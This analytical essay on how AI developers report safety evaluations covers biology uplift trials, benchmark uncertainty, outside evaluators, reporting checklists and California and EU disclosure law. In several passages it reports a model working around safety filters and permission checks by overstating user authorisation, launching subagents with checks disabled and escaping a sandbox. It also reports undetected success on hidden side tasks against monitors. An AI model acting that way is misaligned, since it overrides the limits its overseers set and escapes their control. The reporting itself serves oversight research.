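Teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Several results suggest that the model is highly capable. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model.

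Other results support the verdict. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team of bacteriophage experts, so specialists still had an advantage. Anthropic also found that the model cited research that was barely relevant and overestimated how original small variations were.

Mowshowitz summarises the section as "Number go up. Number not yet high enough", and asks what number would have been high enough. He worries that each model will improve a little on the last and pass, until someone eventually works around the remaining weaknesses without any warning from the tests. This is a good objection to any verdict a company reaches by comparing a model with its predecessor, because a company that accepts 15 days on the grounds that 8.4 was acceptable may accept 27 next time.

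The company's reasons have also changed little. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April. They look familiar beside the later ones:

| Weakness | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ideas | Weak where work needs "genuinely novel approaches" | "weak novel ideation" | Overrates the novelty of small variations |
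| Judgement | Poor at putting feasible plans first | "poor strategic judgment" | "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" |
| Technical detail | Poor sense of how complex an experiment should be | "poor technical calibration" | Poor sense of which details matter |

The repetition could be accurate, since models built by the same company in the same year may well share faults. Anthropic acknowledges it in November with the words "like previous models". But a reader can't tell whether the faults are shrinking. The verdict depends mostly on the model's weaknesses, and the closest thing to a score for those is feasibility, since working days saved measure its strengths. A company could answer Mowshowitz by announcing in advance that, say, two reports above 6 out of 10 from teams without specialists would trigger the threshold. It could still overrule the result, but it would have to explain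 why.

The September evidence shows that a threshold can be reported as "not crossed" even when the findings conflict substantially. In an exercise run by Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the most innovative plan came from generalists. Both Anthropic and its partner concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. This seems close to the definition of CB-2, which is about doing without a scarce specialist. However, the exercise covered only one scenario, about protecting crops, and the specialists still spotted technical problems that the model had missed.

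Automated tests gave similar results. On a test of predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th-percentile score of 57 skilled human participants, and Anthropic judged that the model matched the best people in the American job market. It also passed the company's mark for notable ability on a test involving harmless viruses used in gene therapy. Anthropic treats such scores as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, and it based its decision on the opinions of human testers.

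*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons. The exercises were similarly small. In September, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, as did 13 of 16 in the November bacteriophage scenario. The 95% intervals are about 45% to 94% and 57% to 93%, so these answers can't show whether the model became more useful between the two cards. People are also poor judges of what they could have done without help.

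Several flaws in the tests would make a model look weaker than it is. Teams in the November exercise had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. In September, the version without safeguards that Anthropic gave to its red team seemed to have worse judgement than the one it released. The outside reviewers suspect that the RNA test gave the model too little computing, and estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. All of these problems make a verdict of "not crossed" more likely, but none is large enough to overturn it.

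Mowshowitz also rejects the card's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's test for Mythos 5.1 had been whether it could see a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and METR's range includes a doubling. Mowshowitz's heading accuses the company of gaslighting its readers, which goes too far, since a brief spurt would not count as sustained. But "not crossed" is a strange label for a result this close, and Anthropic had admitted in September that its measures lag and might miss a very recent acceleration.

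### Scores that cannot separate two models

Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single capability score, and is unusually careful to publish its uncertainty:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

The intervals come from recalculating the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The gap between the oldest and newest model is 2.5 points, and each interval is at least 9 points wide. The reasonable conclusion is that the three models are about equally capable, which is roughly what Anthropic concludes in words. A reader who sees only the scores, without the intervals, will take the table as a ranking.

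Rankings can also depend on the version of a test. On the newer version of a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the older version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reports both sets of scores, so readers can see that the order reversed, and says the differences do not matter for CB-1.

The choice of comparison matters as much. In an automated search for misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. "Safer than its predecessor" and "less safe than our previous release" would both be defensible headlines. Anthropic avoids misleading readers either way by giving all the comparisons in one sentence.

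OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation using over 54,000 coding tasks.

The strength of the evidence for "half as many" depends on the number of flags, not on the large number of tasks that makes the phrase sound precise. If Astra had 10 flags and Sol had 20, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to misbehave. If the counts were 100 and 200, chance would be a very poor explanation. Reporting both counts would let readers judge how likely it is that the difference arose by chance.

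Another reason to read the flag count cautiously is that OpenAI reports, in the same list of findings, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. A model may collect fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to see. The difference in monitorability may be too small to explain why the flags fell by half, or may affect a different kind of monitoring, but readers need to know about it. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show. A template that printed each result in its own box would make these connections easy to miss.

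### What people found by hand

Human testers produce evidence that is harder to tabulate. Three chemists rated how much help Mythos 5.1 would give someone making a weapon, on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it 0. Anthropic reported this disagreement rather than the average of 2, which none of the chemists gave. It doesn't explain whether the third chemist asked different questions, had less experience with language models or had higher standards.

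The testers also noticed a pattern in the model's mistakes that the card's scores do not show. The model offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plan. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others kept them in their plans. This is mildly reassuring about weapons risk, because the people who most need the model's help are the least able to correct it. It also means that a legitimate laboratory needs to have the model's protocols checked by someone who could have written them.

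The clearest example of a finding that fit no template field came from Anthropic's monitoring of the model in use inside the company. Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents (copies that work on part of a task) with permission checks turned off. According to Anthropic, it was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

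As with the sandbox escape, an attack success rate would not have revealed this, because the users were doing ordinary work, not attacking the system. A verdict of "low" alignment risk would not have revealed it either. A customer can act on the bespoke description, for example by enforcing permissions in a part of the system that the model can't change.

The description also has gaps. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Its summary doesn't give the count, and the rate includes only cases the monitor caught. In the same summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

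Findings like this can become routine entries. The September card described the model's escape from a sandbox during outside testing as a single incident under its own heading. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the November card includes a numbered entry on "Sandbox Escapes", which has no counterpart in the September table of contents. The company seems to have described an unexpected event in prose and then given the subject a regular place. The same could happen with disabled permission checks, and later readers could then compare models on them.

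### Why developers leave things out

A full account of how a red team got useful help with a weapon would give the same help to anyone who read it. But a developer can describe a failure without explaining how the red team produced it. For example, Anthropic reports that reviewers caught calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and quantities that turned out to be guesses. Readers can learn from this what kind of mistake the model makes without learning how to build a weapon.

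In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google's card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, mentioned tests from which the company had learned a lot but withheld the results. He found several cases of the same thing in Anthropic's 150-page card. He objects less to the reason for withholding results than to the practice itself. Such statements reassure readers that testing took place but give them nothing to judge it by.

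Confidentiality is the other main reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic's claim that AI has not dramatically accelerated its research rests partly on internal measures that could reveal a great deal to a rival, and it redacted many of them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the verdict that Mowshowitz disputes most strongly. Anthropic also examined cases in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than a skilled researcher would have, but chose not to quote any of them. Readers learn the types of failure, such as stating guesses as facts or exaggerating how complete the work was, but see no examples that would show how serious they are.

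On the RNA test, Anthropic found that two newer measures distinguished recent models better than the original ones. It reports all four, but still applies its marks for notable ability to the originals, partly for consistency with earlier cards. This is a reasonable compromise, because changing the measures with each release would make it impossible to see progress. However, it means the official marks use the measures that distinguish current models less well.

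Critics disagree about how long a card should be, and sometimes one critic objects to both short and long ones. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones, which he calls "giant doorstops". Both complaints make sense if the problem is that text unchanged from earlier cards buries the new results.

Anthropic's August report on alignment risk sets out numbered claims, and its September card lists only what changed. The card covers claims 5 to 8 in one sentence because they needed no update. *Lazy Prices* suggests that investors needed a similar list of changes in annual reports.

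An update can still understate a change. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against instructions without getting caught. On one test of this, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker, mainly because it now uses a better monitor:

| Model and monitor | Undetected success, extended reasoning off | Undetected success, extended reasoning on |
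|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older monitor | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, newer monitor | 22% | 13.9% |

This comparison suits a reader asking about the company's own safety, which depends on whether oversight has kept up with the model. A customer with a weaker monitor should pay attention to the doubling instead. The claim was worded the same way for both readers.

### Outside evaluators and redaction

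Anthropic's card quotes METR's account of Mythos 5.1 at length. METR had access to the model for ten working days. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and it ran three tasks of its own. The model did much better than earlier ones at training a small language model quickly, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it for similar work. It did worse than experts on the two tasks that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks.

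METR qualifies its findings instead of issuing a verdict. It says what would make its evidence misleading, attaches "likely" or "tentatively" to particular claims, and suspects that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model helped them, a remark Anthropic published in its own card. In footnotes that a hurried reader could miss, METR also says that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold and that it relied partly on a source it could not disclose. Anthropic writes in its summary that "METR's findings were consistent with our assessment", which is accurate but makes the outside check sound broader than it was.

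No outside body reviewed the biology verdict in this way. Outside partners designed tests, ran the crop exercise and graded some of the results, but the conclusion was Anthropic's alone. The outside reviewers of that verdict call this "highly concerning", especially since so much depends on a few experts' opinions. As a model, they point to a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Under this approach, an assessor sees the non-public data, asks questions, and publishes a conclusion about the risk without the hazardous details. This would answer the developers' best argument for secrecy, though readers would have to trust the assessor.

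Trust in an outside assessor depends on what the assessor is free to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

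These terms are a clear improvement on a summary written by the company being tested. Much will depend on whether evaluators mark each redaction and name its subject, so that readers know what is missing and can discount the conclusion accordingly, because a text with unmarked cuts would seem complete. The right to ask for a delay may matter even more, because models are now replaced so quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and its replacement on November 9, so an outside report held back for two months would have reached customers about a week before the model was replaced.

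## Reporting standards and laws for AI evaluation results

A reader who knows what a complete report contains can notice when something is missing, even if the report doesn't mention the omission. Researchers have therefore proposed lists of facts that every report on an AI test should include, leaving the wording to the writer. California and the European Union now require developers to report some of this information, and the US standards agency has drafted its own templates.

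### STREAM and its 28 criteria

The most detailed list covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Examples of what a report must state |
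|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; how graders were checked |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | Which safeguards were switched on; which tools the model had |
| Performance | Average or best score, with an interval and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Human experts' scores and qualifications |
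| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For the uncertainty criterion, the minimum is a confidence interval or an equivalent measure. To earn the full point, the developer must also say how many times it ran the test.

STREAM includes invented sample answers that illustrate good reporting. In one, the developer explains that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them. The developer also says it registered this cut-off with an outside body before the test. The 2% cut-off on the invented chatbot's label came with no such explanation.

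The criterion on changing the conclusion would answer Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's biology verdicts, which was what number would have been high enough.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent stock answers by asking narrow questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. "Experts wrote the questions" would pass as an answer if they asked only how the developer built the test, but it answers neither of these questions. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

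STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a bad test described in full can earn every point. That is reasonable, because readers can then see that the test was bad. A bigger limitation is that the first version doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift trials, because Anthropic's recent verdicts on biological weapons depend mostly on what human testers concluded.

### Three reports measured against the list

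Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The raters had helped write the standard, but they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before finalising them.

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
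| OpenAI, o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Much of the missing information was of a kind that a competitor had published. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in one or more of the three reports. (The total is 23 rather than 28, apparently because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) On one virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

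Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known about this recommendation, which SecureBio had not yet published, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have had no reason to suspect that the models would score differently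 from each other in another format.

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. Including a sample question with the dangerous parts redacted would have helped.

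The three reports are now about a year and a half old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was already becoming more detailed.

### Who tested the model, and on what terms

A fully documented score can still mislead if the testers had only two days to work or depended on the developer for their next contract. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports also describe the testers and the conditions they worked under. It rates 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, scoring each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

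| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Of the 20 reports, 13 contained nothing about access and resources, 17 contained nothing about selection and pay, and none covered either topic thoroughly. Some of these omissions are excusable because many of the reports came from developers testing their own models, so readers can guess who paid. But all seven reports from outside testers, including METR and government institutes, also scored zero for selection and pay.

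The meaning of an evaluation score depends on the testers' access to the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's filters for biological risk were off during the assessment. Readers therefore know that the scores describe what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. With the filters on, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked the capability or that the filters had blocked its answers.

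Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that says nobody reviewed it and explains why. Compulsory fields can be useful even when the answer is "none", because without the field a reader might assume that a review took place.

### Notes that a program attaches to a score

STREAM and Audit Cards both require someone to do extra writing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to avoid this by collecting published test results and adding notes about what is missing.

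The program first works out which results belong together. One source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4", and a score for a benchmark may come from only part of it. A reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, for instance, turns out to be for accuracy on a version called MATH-500. The program then produces four notes:

| Note | Question | How the program decides |
|---|---|---|
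| Reproducibility | Could somebody else rerun the test? | Looks for settings such as the maximum length of an answer |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Scores how much of a list of 28 fields is filled in |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels the source as the developer or an outside party, and adds the benchmark's known risks |
| Comparability | Can readers compare it with other scores? | Flags gaps above 5% and lists differences in set-up |

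Readers can see these notes in two views. The research view lists the missing settings and might report that two scores differ by 0.07 and that the testers used different settings. The default summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, gives the same information in plain sentences. When settings are missing, it prints "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

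This wording is templated, and the rule behind it has a small flaw. For ordinary benchmarks, the reproducibility check requires both the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. A tester who published the prompts but left out the length limit would apparently get the same sentence, which would be wrong in that case.

Reuel and colleagues avoid letter grades and pass marks. They based the two views on interviews with 12 people, including engineers and policy staff, and the feedback was generally positive. One policy participant called the time the cards save "huge". They have not yet systematically tested whether readers understand the notes.

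### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues ran the program on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them.

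A warning that applies to 96.5% of results hardly helps a reader choose between them. The warning is accurate each time, but until more testers publish their settings, it will be about as useful as a generic disclaimer such as "AI systems can make mistakes".

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, the equivalent of three filled fields out of 28. This figure probably understates how much documentation exists. The program takes most of its benchmark information from another automated collection, which had matching records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other two-thirds, a field could be empty because nobody had documented the benchmark or because the collection did not yet cover it.

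For 98.2% of the pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, which is a problem because nobody else has checked it. That party was usually not the model's developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (tests of multi-step tasks), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Checking results matters because testers often disagree. Of 181 measurements reported by more than one organisation, 94 (52%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the same threshold applies to short and long tests, but a buyer could easily mistake a difference in test set-up for a difference between products.

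### What the law requires

The EU and California both specify what developers must report, but not how to word it. The American draft standard is voluntary and requires even less.

| | Fixes fields? | Fixes wording? | Penalty for a false or empty statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code's model report | Yes, in detail | No | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
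| California's SB 53 | Yes, a short list | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| NIST draft | Eight headings, one of them compulsory | No | None |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, which is similar to STREAM's question about what would change the conclusion. They must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so they can't pick only flattering examples.

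Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. The full report goes to the regulator, which is a drawback for buyers because the developer has to publish a summary only in some circumstances.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires public reports. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold doesn't measure danger, so a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing doesn't have to report on it.

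Most of the compulsory items are simple facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps they took under their own safety framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that a system card containing this information counts as the report. The law doesn't require the number of tests, a failure rate or a confidence interval. An invented developer might therefore write:

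> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework. The results were within acceptable limits. Outside evaluators tested the model before release.

This addresses the first three summaries in three sentences, all of which could be true of any large developer. It would score almost no points under STREAM. The state's Attorney General, who alone can sue, would have to decide whether it is detailed enough to count as a summary.

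The law forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A warning that a model "could" help someone build a weapon might be misleading if the developer already knew that it had done so, much like the warnings at issue in the cases against Alphabet and Facebook. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That definition would almost certainly exclude the invented chatbot's failures in long conversations, along with most of what a buyer wants to know.

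California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (published by Public.Law) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for making false statements or failing to publish a compliant report. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the California maximum is 0.005% of revenue per violation, while the EU maximum is 3%, or $600 million.

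One provision deals well with redaction, a problem that outside evaluators also face. A developer may redact trade secrets or dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of the public report at least learn that something was removed. They don't see developers' assessments of the risks from using models internally, which go confidentially to the state's emergency services office, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

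*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is intended as a proposal for a voluntary international standard and has no legal force. Its template for documenting models has eight headings, including intended use, training and evaluation, which writers can fill in with free text. Only the information identifying the model is compulsory, so a developer could publish nothing about evaluation and still claim to follow the template.

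The draft does require developers who publish information on any of the eight subjects to put it under the matching heading. Programs could then find and compare the same entry across many models, as they do with bank privacy forms. The draft also allows any group to write a stricter "profile" for its own field. Hospitals, for example, could agree to make evaluation compulsory.

The draft only recommends accuracy. Developers "should" provide factual information, and Amironesei and Dunietz define "should" as advice. The templates also cover models without the filters that developers usually put around them. Filters can greatly change what users see, as they did for the two Mistral models in AILuminate, so a buyer of a finished product would need another document.

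### Selective reporting and box-filling

The main argument for fixed fields is that they expose what a developer would rather leave out or did not think to include. The ratings of the 2025 reports support this. Although those reports were among the most detailed available, raters using a checklist quickly found missing figures, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro those figures changed the interpretation of the results.

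However, a checklist exposes gaps only in the tests the developer reports. None of STREAM's 28 criteria calls for a list of every test the developer ran. A company could run ten tests, get worrying results on three, publish only the other seven with complete documentation, and still earn every available point. Registering all the tests in advance would make this much harder, but the field for a link to such a registration was empty for every benchmark in the Evaluation Cards audit.

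Critics of fixed fields worry that people will fill them with the minimum that will be accepted. The tens of thousands of untouched templates on Hugging Face show that headings achieve little when nobody checks the text under them. A ban on false statements can also encourage uninformative ones. "Within acceptable limits" is hard to prove false, while anyone with the test log can check "6 of 400 attempts succeeded", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the first, as lawyers do in company filings. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this incentive, because a reasonable mistake in a figure isn't a violation.

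Some disclosure questions are easier to answer with boilerplate than others. "How many questions were in the test?" has no stock answer, and a blank is obvious. "Why is the risk acceptable?" is more important, but any paragraph on the subject looks like an answer, and only someone who has seen the evidence can tell whether it is sound. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

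Detailed rules also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, argues that lawmakers should start by requiring openness, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If California had written STREAM's 2025 criteria into law, developers would now be documenting benchmarks carefully while basing their verdicts on human trials that the criteria don't cover. A law could avoid this by requiring a few facts that apply to any test, such as the sample size, the result, the uncertainty and the testers' access, and leaving the rest to a standard that experts can revise.

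There is still little evidence from SB 53's first year. Since a system card can serve as the required report, the 2026 cards suggest that the leading developers publish far more than the law requires. But they were already publishing long cards before the law took effect, so it can't explain much of this disclosure.

Some evidence suggests that companies complete parts of their safety frameworks, which SB 53 also requires, as a formality. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, and a description without a number appears to satisfy that requirement.

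*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, says that how much detail to demand in a framework is one of the choices that will shape the law's effect. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers. The emergency services office must also begin publishing annual anonymised summaries of serious incidents. Neither task includes checking whether the transparency reports are informative, so outside researchers will probably have to rate them, as Reed and colleagues did with the 2025 reports.
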